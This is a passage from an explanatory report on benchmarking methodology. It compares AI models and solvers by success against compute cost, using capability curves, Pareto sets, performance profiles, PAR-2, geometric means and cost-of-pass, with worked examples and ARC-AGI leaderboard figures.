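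The same test works for capability curves, with the budget *t* in place of *k* and tasks in place of problems. It would find nothing for A and B, because each model's largest lead rests on only three tasks. Token counts for solved tasks are more informative here than passes and failures, since A needed fewer tokens on all six tasks that both models solved. If the models were equally efficient, all six would favour the same model only 1 time in 32. So there is some evidence that A is more efficient on the easier tasks.

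As with a single curve, adding tasks helps more than adding attempts per task. Yang's simulations of DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens detected the base model's late lead 88% of the time with about a million generations spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time with the same number spread over 1,000.

### Score and cost on the ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes some of the best-known plots of score against cost. In its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, each point is a system, and lines connect one model's effort levels. A point's horizontal position is the system's average cost per task. Some tasks may have cost far more, so the lines aren't strictly capability curves. But the idea of dominance still applies. One point dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two.

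The June 2025 figures in ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best* show how often the leader can change. On ARC-AGI-2, five systems with scores above zero were non-dominated:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini Beta (low) | 0.4% | $0.013 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.3% | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking 16k) | 5.9% | $0.486 |
| o3 (high) | 6.5% | $0.834 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking 16k) | 8.6% | $1.93 |

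The most expensive system, o3-pro, cost $7.55 per task and scored 4.9%, below four cheaper systems. Later that year, The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported a closer result on ARC-AGI-1, where Grok 4 scored about 68% at about $1 per task and GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51.

A new release can dominate most older models without dominating all of them. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described that model, released in July 2026, as setting a new frontier on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, with over 90% on both at negligible cost. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-1 and 98.5% for Claude Fable 5, released a month earlier, so Fable 5 remained the choice for anyone who wanted the extra percentage point regardless of cost.

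The ranking of effort levels can reverse unexpectedly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 model's score and total cost at six effort levels under two scaffolds. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only its own notes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Effort | Standard: cost in $ thousands | Standard: score | Adapter: cost in $ thousands | Adapter: score |
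|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 26.1 | 62.7% | 17.3 | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 37.3 | 59.3% | 18.1 | 98.4% |
| high | 40.7 | 54.8% | 18.8 | 99.9% |
| medium | 48.1 | 38.6% | 19.3 | 98.4% |
| low | 38.2 | 17.5% | 21.3 | 98.0% |
| none | 49.8 | 35.2% | 23.5 | 96.7% |

Under the standard scaffold, "max" scores highest and costs least, presumably because a model that reasons more wastes fewer moves. With the adapter, the choice between "max" and "high" depends on the budget, since "high" scores 1.3 points more but costs about $1,500 more. Those two are the only non-dominated settings of the twelve. Every adapter run beat every standard run on both score and cost, so using the adapter mattered more than the effort level, which a comparison of effort levels alone would have missed.

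A lead of 1.3 points could easily be chance. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists passes and failures by task, which allows a rough check on a similar gap. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the model solved eight only at the "max" setting and three only at the "high" setting. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. With twice as many tasks and the same pattern, it would still occur about 5% of the time.

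By November 2026, the top scores had nearly converged. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% each on ARC-AGI-1, and between 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The page doesn't include cost, which is the main thing left to compare when scores are this close. The leaderboard does plot cost, but a note there limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That rule would exclude all twelve of the GPT-6 Astra runs above.

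### Reporting every system that leads somewhere

When curves cross, a tester should name each system that leads at some budget and give the range of budgets where it leads. In the invented data, A leads or ties at budgets up to 12 million tokens, and B leads or ties from 6 million tokens up. When budgets are measured in dollars, B leads or ties at every budget. A reader can use either result without knowing how the tester would weight the budgets.

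A list of leaders can still omit a good choice. Suppose model C solves 40% of the tasks at 1 million tokens, 50% at 6 million, 70% at 20 million and 80% at 50 million. It never leads at these budgets, but it beats B at the smallest and A at the two largest, so neither dominates it. It's also never more than 10 points behind the leader, which makes it the safest of the three for a user who doesn't know the budget. The report should therefore include systems that never lead if no other system dominates them.

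Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, propose this larger group, which they call the anytime Pareto set, as the proper result of a comparison when the budget is unknown. They compare two optimizers by the win probability at each budget:

p_AB(t) = P(A is ahead at t) + ½·P(the two tie at t).

A beats B at *t* if this measure exceeds one half, and dominates B if it beats B at every budget on a grid fixed in advance. The set contains every system that no other dominates. The measure uses only the order of results on each problem, so it needs no common quality scale, but a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. It can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no system beats all the others.

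For pass-or-fail tasks the formula simplifies to

p_AB(t) = ½ + ½·[S_A(t) − S_B(t)],

so beating a system just means having the higher capability curve, and circles can't occur. The remaining difference is that Wurth and colleagues require a lead at every budget on the grid, so a single tie is enough to keep a system in the set.

Their procedure, Polarbear, also determines how many problems to run. After each batch, it drops any system that another dominates with a posterior probability of at least 99%. It keeps both systems in a pair but stops comparing them once there is at least a 99% posterior probability that they cross or are practically equivalent. On seven collections of recorded optimizer runs, a fixed sample of 1,000 problems would have needed more runs than these races did on average, and would still have left some pairs undecided in nearly half of them.

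An AI tester would need to change Polarbear's default of treating win probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as equivalent. On pass-or-fail tasks, that range covers differences of up to 10 percentage points in the share solved, and many of the gaps that developers announce are smaller. A narrower range would make those gaps detectable, but the race would need more tasks, and many AI benchmarks have only a hundred or so.

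## Comparing each system with the best one on each task

Capability curves don't show how two systems compare on the same task, where they can differ greatly. After the release of MIPLIB 2010, a standard set of optimization problems, three leading commercial solvers were nearly equal on average, but Maher and colleagues note that their results on individual problems differed by a factor of up to 1,500. Solver researchers often show such differences with performance profiles, which compare the time or compute each system used on a task with the least that any system used on it.

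### The performance ratio and the profile

Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), start from the performance ratio. If t(p,s) is the cost at which system *s* solves task *p*, the ratio is

r(p,s) = t(p,s) / (lowest cost of any system on task *p*).

The best system on a task has a ratio of 1, and a system that needs three times as many tokens has a ratio of 3. A system that fails the task has an infinite ratio. The performance profile of system *s* is then

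ρₛ(τ) = the share of tasks *p* with r(p,s) ≤ τ.

The height at the left end, where τ = 1, is the share of tasks on which the system used the least compute. The height at the right end, where τ is very large, is the share of tasks that the system solved at all.

Model A used the fewest tokens on tasks 1 to 6, where Model B used three to four times as many. Only Model B solved tasks 7 to 9.

| Factor τ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 10 |
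|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

A needs the least compute on more tasks than B does, but B solves 50% more tasks than A when both can use up to four times the least compute needed for each task.

A's line is flat partly because of the budget. A's attempt at task 9 stopped at 50 million tokens, and B needed 40 million, so we know only that A's ratio is above 1.25. With more tokens, A might have solved tasks 8, 9 and 10 within a factor of 4. But its ratio on task 7 is already above 4.2, so at best it would have matched B at 90%.

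Dolan and Moré tested four optimizers on a set of control and estimation problems, with a limit of one hour per problem. LOQO was the fastest on 61% of them, MINOS needed the smallest multiple of the best time to solve 75%, and SNOPT solved over 90% if allowed more than 40 times the best time. The best choice therefore depended on how much speed a user would give up for reliability. On a larger set of problems, LOQO had the highest profile at every multiple but was the fastest on only about 58% of the problems, so a system with the highest profile throughout can still lose on many tasks.

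### Why a few costly tasks can't dominate

B used 85 million tokens on its nine successes, including 40 million on task 9. Halving the tokens used on task 9 would cut the total by almost a quarter, while halving those used on task 1 would cut it by about 0.2%. In a profile, each of the ten tasks can move the curve by at most 10 percentage points, however many tokens it takes.

Dolan and Moré prove that, for any number of tasks *n*, changing the results on one task moves a profile by at most 1/*n* at any factor. They also show that small errors on many tasks change a profile only slightly. If each of a system's ratios changes by at most ε, the area between its old and new profiles is at most ε.

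The second result limits the area between the curves, but a small change in the ratios can still cause a large change in the height at a particular factor. B's ratio is exactly 4 on tasks 1 and 4. If both ratios rose to 4.01, B's height at a factor of 4 would drop from 90% to 70%, though the curve as a whole would hardly move. When quoting the height at one factor, it's therefore worth also checking the heights at slightly smaller and larger factors.

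Giving every task equal weight also hides how much the extra tokens cost. Using 0.3 million tokens instead of 0.1 million gives the same ratio as using 30 million instead of 10 million, but wastes a hundredth as much money. A customer with a fixed mix of work should also look at the total cost.

### How a third system can reverse the order of two others

Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, point out that a profile compares each solver with the best one, not with the other solvers. They use a small invented table of results for solvers A, B and C, which are unrelated to models A and B.

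| Cost on problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

In an example from Gould and Scott, removing the best solver from the comparison reverses the order of two others. Solver A is the best on four of the five problems. With A included, solver C looks like a good second choice for a user who wants to solve 60% of the problems efficiently, because it solves that many within a factor of 2 of the best solver on each problem, while solver B needs a factor of 2.5. When Gould and Scott remove A and redraw the profiles, B does better than C.

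| Factor | B, with A included | C, with A included | B, with A removed | C, with A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

With solver A included, B and C each lead at some factors. With A removed, B leads at every factor below 4.

Removing solver A doesn't change the other solvers' costs. On problem 4, solver C still costs four times as much as solver B, but the lowest cost rises from 1 to 5, which divides both ratios by five. On problem 1, where C was already the best, the ratios stay the same. The steps in the curves therefore move left by different amounts, and this can change which curve is higher.

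Gould and Scott found this with real solvers on 207 linear least-squares problems, which ask for the best fit to a set of linear equations. The solver ma97 was the fastest on 59% of them, though it also failed the most often, and diag was the fastest on 34%. A third solver, mi35, had the lowest profile at every factor up to 5, so readers would probably have ranked it last. But when Gould and Scott removed ma97 from the comparison, mi35 did better than diag at every factor up to 10. This change in ranking matters to anyone who can't use the leading system, such as a company that isn't allowed to send its data to a particular AI provider.

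### Ways to rank the other systems

The simplest remedy is to draw a separate profile for each pair of systems. With only two systems, the plot shows which is better at each factor. But 13 systems make 78 pairs, and the results can form cycles.

Gould and Scott instead remove the leading solver, redraw the profiles, and repeat until only two solvers are left. In a larger set of least-squares solvers, this put mi35 in second place and showed that another solver, rif, was better than it had looked in the original plot. The tester must first choose the range of factors used to pick the leader, since the solver that leads at a factor of 1 may not lead at 5.

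Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018), in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, combine the successive plots into one. After each round they remove the solver with the most wins or the lowest average ratio, and at the end they average each solver's profiles over all the rounds. On Gould and Scott's table, this ranks the solvers in the order A, B, C. At a factor of 2, for example, solver B is at 70% and solver C at 60%. But B's 70% is the average of 40% with solver A included and 100% without it, so it is no longer the share of problems that B solved within a factor of 2 of the best solver. The heights also still depend on which solvers are included.

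Dividing every cost by that of one fixed reference system solves this last problem, because adding a new system then doesn't change the existing curves. (Data profiles similarly divide by the size of the problem.) But the choice of reference can still favour one system. With solver A as the reference, C solves 60% of the problems within twice A's cost, while B solves 40%. With solver B as the reference, C matches or beats B's cost on only two of the five problems. The reference also has to solve the tasks, because otherwise there is no cost to divide by. For AI agents, the cost of having a skilled person do each task would be a good reference, since it doesn't change when a company releases a new model.

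### Performance profiles in machine learning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms, uses performance profiles in the original sense. A training algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, and AlgoPerf measures how long each one takes to train a network to a target level. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition. In the track that allowed tuning for each task, the winner was the fastest on only two of eight tasks, but it reached the target on seven.

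An algorithm that just misses the target gets no credit, which can change the ranking a lot. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 entries on nine tasks. When the targets were made 12% easier, a version of the algorithm Muon rose from sixth place to first. The same can happen in agent benchmarks that turn a graded score into a pass or a fail.

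*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) uses the name "performance profile" for a different plot. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, for instance by playing video games. The plot shows

F(τ) = the share of runs with a normalised score above τ,

with a confidence band around it. Here τ is a score instead of a factor, and one system's curve doesn't depend on the others. The plot is close to a slice through the attainment function of López-Ibáñez and colleagues at a single budget.

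Some recent work applies ratio-based profiles to language models, but mostly to the quality of their results. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) does this for machine-learning engineering agents. Ratios of quality depend on which measure the tester uses, such as accuracy or error rate. Accuracies of 99% and 98% differ by a factor of only 1.01, while the corresponding error rates of 1% and 2% differ by a factor of 2.

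*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) comes closer to profiling compute use. It compares four ways for a language model to search for solutions to number puzzles and Sudoku, and draws profiles of the win rate and the win rate per token. The win rate per token is the average win rate on a group of puzzles divided by the average number of tokens, so it doesn't use the number of tokens needed to solve each puzzle.

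Their results also show why relative scores are hard to compare across studies. They summarise each profile by the area under it. For win rate, their method gets 8.99 with GPT-4o but 7.20 with o3-mini, even though it won at least as often with o3-mini on every group of puzzles they tried with both models. The area is probably smaller with o3-mini because they compared the methods separately for each model, so the two areas have different baselines.

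No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to plot Dolan and Moré's performance profile for language-model agents using the cost of reaching success on each task. Recent benchmarks use simpler summaries. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, reports the cost per correct solution and sorts the models into levels by dominance. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) plots the success rate on 75 healthcare tasks against the total cost of running them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 38 tasks for $136, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 43 for $354. These totals don't show whether Opus costs more on most tasks or much more on a few. A performance profile could help distinguish these cases.

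Such a profile would need several attempts per task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents' token use varies widely between runs of the same programming problem, especially on the expensive ones. Solvers' running times can also vary a lot. When Maher and colleagues changed only the order of one problem's constraints, a solver's time ranged from 22 to 100 seconds.

With this much variation, the least compute any system uses on a task depends partly on luck, and it tends to fall as more systems take part. Suppose several identical agents each have an even chance of needing 1 million or 2 million tokens on any task. With two such agents, each uses the fewest tokens, or ties for the fewest, on 75% of tasks. With ten, this falls to about 50%, although the agents are no worse. Using each agent's median token count over several attempts reduces the problem. The AlgoPerf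 competition also took the median of five repetitions.

### What a new release does to older profiles

On a public leaderboard, every strong new model would change the profiles of the older ones. Suppose model D solves tasks 1 to 6 with half as many tokens as model A and fails the other four. A's share of wins falls from 60% to zero. At a factor of 4, B led A by 90% to 60% before D was added, but now A leads B by 60% to 30%, even though neither model's capability curve has changed.

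*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduces the AlgoPerf benchmark, warns that the winners' scores in two successive contests can't show how much faster training has become. It recommends publishing the raw times so other researchers can draw new profiles from them. An AI leaderboard could likewise publish the compute each model needed to solve each task, and put a date on any profile it draws.

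Safety thresholds need an absolute measure, because the danger depends on what a model can do within a budget that an attacker can afford. If every model became ten times cheaper to use for breaking into computer networks, many more people could pay for an attack. Capability curves in dollars would shift, but the ratios on the tasks the models already solved would stay the same. If a rival released a cheaper model, an older model's profile would drop even though the older model was as dangerous as before and its capability curve in dollars had not changed.

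## Reducing a curve to one number

Ranking models on a leaderboard and deciding whether a model has crossed a safety policy's threshold both usually require one number per model. The formula for that number determines how much each part of the capability curve counts. The table applies six formulas to models A and B at a budget of 50 million tokens. *L* is the budget and tᵢ is the number of tokens a model uses before succeeding on task *i*, both in millions, and *n* is the number of tasks.

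| Summary | Formula | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | number of tasks with tᵢ ≤ L, divided by n | 60% | 90% | B |
| PAR-2 | mean of tᵢ, with failures entered as 2L | 40.4 | 18.5 | B |
| Geometric mean | (∏ tᵢ)^(1/n), with failures entered as 2L | 3.7 | 4.9 | A |
| Shifted geometric mean, s = 1 | (∏ (tᵢ + s))^(1/n) − s, with failures entered as 2L | 7.2 | 6.3 | B |
| Area under the curve, logarithmic axis | ∫ S(t) dt/t from t₀ to L, divided by ln(L/t₀), with t₀ = 0.1 | 46% | 38% | A |
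| Cost per success | everything spent, divided by the number of successes | 34.0 | 15.0 | B |

Higher is better for tasks solved and for the area, and lower is better for the rest. At a budget of 3 million tokens, A is ahead by all six formulas. At 50 million tokens, which system is ahead depends on the formula.

### PAR-2 and its penalty

PAR-2 is penalised average runtime with a penalty factor of two. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page, the 2026 contest ranks solvers by PAR-2 in every track.

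With a budget of 3 million tokens, A solves six tasks for a total of 3.9 million and fails four, which count as 6 million each, so its score is (3.9 + 24)/10 = 2.79. B solves five tasks for 7 million and fails five, so its score is (7 + 30)/10 = 3.70. A wins because its score is lower. With a budget of 50 million, A scores (3.9 + 400)/10 = 40.4 and B scores (85 + 100)/10 = 18.5, so B wins. B takes the lead at a budget of 12 million, when it solves its seventh task.

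At the larger budget, A's successes contribute only 1% of its PAR-2 score. If A needed ten times as many tokens for every task it solves, its score would worsen only from 40.4 to 43.9. When the budget is far larger than the number of tokens a typical success uses, PAR-2 is close to a count of failures.

A PAR-2 score can also improve when the budget rises, as *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* points out, because a larger budget can turn a penalized failure into a success. B scores 20.5 with a budget of 39.9 million tokens and 16.5 with 40 million. PAR-2 scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same budget.

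PAR-2 takes running time into account as well as the number of problems solved, which can change a ranking. *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (Inoue, Yasuda and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for programs that count the paths through a network. The official ranking counted how many of 150 problems each program solved within 600 seconds. A program called Drifters came fourth with 110, five more than the next program. It spent a fixed 100 seconds preparing for each problem, which the official ranking did not penalise. When the organisers rescored the contest with PAR-2, Drifters dropped in the ranking. Its preparation had added about 11,000 seconds over 110 successes, as much as about nine failures at 1,200 seconds each.

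Inoue and colleagues add that Drifters would not have relied on a fixed preparation time if the contest had used PAR-2. AI developers can adapt to a scoring rule in the same way. If a leaderboard counts only solved tasks, they have an incentive to enter their models at the highest effort setting.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for problems with yes-or-no variables and whole-number weights, switched its main rankings to PAR-2 this year. According to CRIL, earlier contests ranked solvers by the number of definitive answers and used time only to break ties. In the main optimization track, the sixth-placed solver would have come second under the old rule, since it solved 354 problems and the second-placed solver solved 348. PAR-2 counts each failure as 7,200 seconds, twice the one-hour limit. Subtracting these penalties from the published totals shows that the second-placed solver took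 about 150 seconds per success and the sixth-placed one about 700.

Whether six more solutions are worth that much extra time depends on the user. The organisers advise against taking the rankings too seriously.

### Geometric means and the area under the curve

The largest values dominate an ordinary average, so Hansen and colleagues don't average runtimes across different functions. They would allow it after taking logarithms, which gives the geometric mean. Doubling any one runtime then changes the result by the same factor, however long that runtime is.

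This is why A leads on the geometric mean at 50 million tokens. A needs only a quarter to a third as many tokens as B on six tasks, and those savings outweigh its three extra failures. But A's lead depends on the size of the penalty. If the tester enters failures as ten times the budget instead of twice, B leads 5.8 to 7.0.

The geometric mean also gives a lot of weight to savings that hardly anyone would notice. Using 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 counts as much as using 10 million instead of 40 million. Optimization researchers often reduce this effect by adding a constant *s* to every value before taking the mean and subtracting it afterwards. With *s* at 1 million tokens, token counts of 0.1 and 0.4 million become 1.1 and 1.4 million, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of less than 1.3. This shift puts B ahead, as would any shift above roughly 0.4 million. A tester should therefore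 choose the shift before seeing the results, for example by asking what number of tokens is too small for users to care about.

The area under the capability curve on a logarithmic axis is the geometric mean in another form. A task solved at cost *t* raises the curve from ln *t* to the right-hand edge at ln *L*, so it adds a strip of length ln(L/t). Averaging the strips gives

area = ln(L/G) / ln(L/t₀),

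where *G* is the geometric mean with each failure entered as *L*. The two measures always rank systems the same way if *t₀* is no higher than the lowest cost to success. On a linear axis, the area is instead 1 minus the ordinary average divided by *L*, again with failures entered as *L*. That version puts B ahead by 73% to 59%.

The logarithmic area gives equal weight to each tenfold range of budgets, so the range from 100,000 to 1 million tokens counts as much as the one from 1 million to 10 million. This is reasonable for someone who has no idea how large the budget will be. Graham and colleagues used a logarithmic scale from a thousandth of a second to an hour to tune solvers on many sets of problems.

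But the ranking can depend on where the budget axis starts. If the plot starts at 2 million tokens instead of 0.1 million, B leads by 63% to 60%, because A's successes below 2 million tokens count the same as successes at 2 million. A leaderboard that publishes an area under the curve should state both ends of the axis.

### The cost of restarting until an attempt succeeds

A user who can recognise a right answer may simply start again after each failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and let *Tₛ* be the average cost of a successful attempt and *T_f* the average cost of a failed one. The user pays for the first attempt and, if it fails, faces the same expected cost *E* again:

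E = p·Tₛ + (1 − p)·(T_f + E).

Solving for *E* gives

E = Tₛ + ((1 − p)/p)·T_f.

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the expected number of failures before the first success. Hansen and colleagues estimate the expected runtime from a set of runs and call the estimate the average runtime, or aRT. When *p* is the observed success rate, the formula reduces to the total compute used in all runs divided by the number of successes. For example, if three attempts succeed after 2 million tokens each and seven fail after 5 million each, the estimate is (6 + 35)/3, or about 13.7 million tokens per success.

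*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for language models, measured in money. The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. In the example, attempts use 4.1 million tokens on average and succeed 30% of the time, which again gives 13.7 million tokens. If no attempt succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite, while COCO leaves the aRT undefined.

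The result depends on when failed attempts stop. If the same agent had given up after 3 million tokens, it would still have had three successes, and the tokens used per success would have fallen to 9 million. But stopping early can also make an agent look worse. If the tester imposed the 5-million-token limit and all seven failed runs would have succeeded at 6 million, the agent would have used only 4.8 million tokens per success without the limit. Hansen and colleagues warn that estimates from simulated restarts are likely to be too pessimistic near an imposed limit when fewer than half of the runs succeed.

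The derivation also assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. These assumptions are plausible when the user reruns the same agent from a clean start, but they fail when the agent keeps notes from earlier attempts, which may help it or lead it to repeat a mistake. Having few attempts is also a problem, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five attempts in a row, which would make its estimated cost infinite.

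Checking answers can also be expensive. At $3 per million tokens, 13.7 million tokens cost $41. If a person needs $5 worth of time to check each attempt, checking the ten attempts that produced three successes adds nearly $17 per success. The figure doesn't apply to a user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, because that user doesn't know when to stop restarting.

This last assumption affects how the measure rates methods that use more compute. Majority voting, for example, generates several answers and returns the most common one. Voting over five answers costs five times as much as generating one, so it lowers the cost per success only if it makes success more than five times as likely. That is impossible once a single answer is right more than 20% of the time. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting, and asking a model to revise its own answer, rarely justified their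 cost. But cost-of-pass assumes that the user can recognise a right answer, and voting is most useful to people who can't.

### One task or many

When each attempt is at a different task, the cost per success can be lower than the average cost of solving a task by restarting until it succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and 10% on the other half, at $1 per attempt. One attempt at each of 100 tasks costs $100 and produces about 50 successes, or $2 per success. Restarting until every task is solved would cost, on average, $1.11 per easy task and $10 per hard one, or $5.56 per task overall.

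Both figures are correct. The first applies to someone who wants as many solved tasks as possible and doesn't mind which ones, such as an attacker looking for any vulnerable computer, while the second applies to someone who needs every task solved. The figures of 34 and 15 million tokens for models A and B are of the first kind, since each model made one attempt per task. They don't imply that A would solve task 7 if it kept trying.

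COCO pools runs only across variants of the same function, which Hansen and colleagues assume are about equally hard. Erol and colleagues instead calculate the cost-of-pass for each problem and then average over problems. One unsolved problem would make that average infinite, so they cap each problem's cost at the price of a human expert. If an expert charges $6 per task in the example above, the average falls to $3.56 because the expert handles the hard half. This assumes the user knows in advance which tasks to send to the expert. A user who finds out by trying the agent first also pays for the failed attempts.

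With this ceiling in place, different models were cheapest on different kinds of problem. Two-digit addition cost about $0.00005 per problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and $0.019 with OpenAI's o1, a much more expensive model. AIME problems cost $15.33 each with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.85 with o1. An average over the two sets would mostly reflect the AIME costs and hide the small model's advantage of nearly 400 to 1 on addition.

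### Three errors in averaging

Comparing A and B only on tasks that both solve means the number of tokens each needed is always known, but the result is a badly misleading summary of the whole benchmark. On tasks 1 to 6, which both solve, A averages 0.65 million tokens and B averages 2.17 million, so B uses 3.3 times as many, or 3.5 times by the geometric mean. This is correct for those six tasks, but B solves 50% more tasks than A overall, and the comparison leaves out every task that only B solves.

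Averaging each system's time over only the problems it solved is worse still. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) compared solvers for logical formulas containing "for all" and "there exists". After one program had simplified the formulas, DynQBF took an average of 53 seconds on the 73 it solved, and CAQE-PRE took 247 seconds on the 219 it solved. DynQBF looks almost five times as fast because it solved a third as many formulas. On the unsimplified formulas, for which the paper also gives PAR-2, CAQE-PRE was well ahead, with a score of 842 to DynQBF's 1,494.

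In the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, one entrant could read only nine of the problems. Ranking solvers only on the problems they all support would have excluded almost the entire problem set, so the official rankings include every problem and count unsupported ones as unsolved.

Another error comes from averaging ratios. Suppose model X costs $1 on one task and $10 on another, while model Y costs $10 and $1. Y's cost divided by X's is 10 on the first task and 0.1 on the second, an average of 5.05. X's cost divided by Y's also averages 5.05, so each model appears to cost five times as much as the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both directions, which removes the contradiction, but it can still mislead a customer. If X costs $1 and $1,000 while Y costs $10 and $100, the geometric mean of the ratios is still 1, even though X's total bill is about nine times Y's.

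The third error is to treat the mix of tasks as neutral. Benchmarks often contain many more easy tasks than hard ones, partly because easy tasks are easier to write and check. Leaving out tasks 1 to 3, which need the least compute in the invented data, reverses the ranking by geometric mean at 50 million tokens, and B leads, 11.9 to 13.5. The ranking reverses because those three tasks gave A's speed on easy work more weight.

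Contest organisers limit this effect with rules for choosing problems. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection* page defines a problem as easy if every solver in a small reference group solved it within 60 seconds. In one main track, 35.5% of the available problems were easy by that definition, and the organisers capped them at 20% of the selection. They also aimed to take the same number of problems from each group of similar ones, and no contributor could supply more than 5% of the total.

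Such a cap makes it easier to tell strong solvers apart, but the average no longer represents a workload in which a third of the problems are easy. An AI benchmark meant to predict savings at a firm should match that firm's mix of work, whereas one meant to detect a dangerous ability may need mostly hard tasks. If the tester publishes separate results for each group of tasks, readers can apply their own weights.

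### Choosing the weights from what the user knows

When two curves cross, the better system depends on the user's utility *u*(*t*), the worth of a solution that costs *t*. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* shows how to choose *u* before seeing the results, from what the user believes about the budget. If all that matters is whether the task is done in time, *u* is the probability that the budget turns out larger than *t*:

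u(t) = P(budget > t).

A system's score is again the average of u over all tasks. When the user's beliefs are vague, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond what the user knows.

| What the user knows about the budget | Worth of a solution that costs t |
|---|---|
| It is exactly L | 1 below L, then 0 |
| It lies somewhere between 0 and L | 1 − t/L below L, then 0 |
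| Its average is m | e^(−t/m) |
| It is at least t₀, and its rough order of magnitude | 1 below t₀, then (t₀/t)^α |

The first row gives the share of tasks solved, and the second gives the same ranking as the ordinary average with each failure counted as using the full budget. In the last row, a larger α means the user expects a budget closer to t₀.

PAR-2 fits the same scheme. Graham and colleagues show that ranking by a penalised average with factor *c* is equivalent to ranking by the average of

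u(t) = 1 − t/(cL) below L, then 0.

With *c* = 2, these are the weights of a user who sees a 50% chance of having the full budget *L* and spreads the other 50% evenly over smaller budgets. With *c* = 10, the chance of having the full budget rises to 90%, so the ranking is closer to one by number of solved tasks. Few people would arrive at exactly these beliefs from their own situation. Graham and colleagues call the SAT Competition's penalty factor and time limit essentially arbitrary.

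For a user who knows only the average budget, the third row gives a clear answer for models A and B. With an average of 5 million tokens, A scores 53% and B 43%. With an average of 20 million, B scores about 65% and A between 58% and 61%. A's score is a range because its four failures are censored runs. Even if all four had succeeded just past 50 million tokens, A's score would be only about 3 points higher, and B would still lead.

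Under the utility approach, a success that uses a very large amount of compute has almost no value, so the tester can stop attempts early and still bound the error. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* proves how many runs are enough, whatever the distribution of compute use. For an average budget of 5 million tokens, about 670 attempts on randomly drawn tasks, each stopped at 15 million tokens, give a score within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller. But many AI benchmarks have only a hundred or so tasks, which is too few for this guarantee.

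The choice of weights can matter a great deal. The same paper examined 972 settings of a SAT solver on about 20,000 problems, picked the best setting under one set of weights and scored it under another. In the worst case, the chosen setting scored 37% lower than the best setting for those weights. For some pairs of weights, the gap was 2% or less. On results from the 2021 SAT Competition's parallel track, each set of weights gave a different top three.

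Users who pay for compute also need to include what they spend on failures. If a solved task is worth *v* dollars and compute costs *a* dollars per million tokens, the average profit per task is

v·S(L) − a·(average spending per task).

To rank systems by average spending alone is to set *v* = 0, which treats solving the task as worth nothing. A user who knows *v* can also use the formula to help choose the budget. Suppose A and B both cost $3 per million tokens. For tasks worth between about $18 and $110 each, the most profitable choice is A with a limit of 2 million tokens. From $110 to $120 it is B with a limit of 20 million, and above $120 it is B with a limit of 40 million.

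## Estimating performance beyond the tested budget

A capability curve stops at the largest budget the tester could pay for, but some users may spend far more. Brown's example was a state that could spend $10 million. Making five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at $10 million per attempt, would cost $5 billion. Testers therefore need ways to project the curve from cheaper attempts.

### What testing costs

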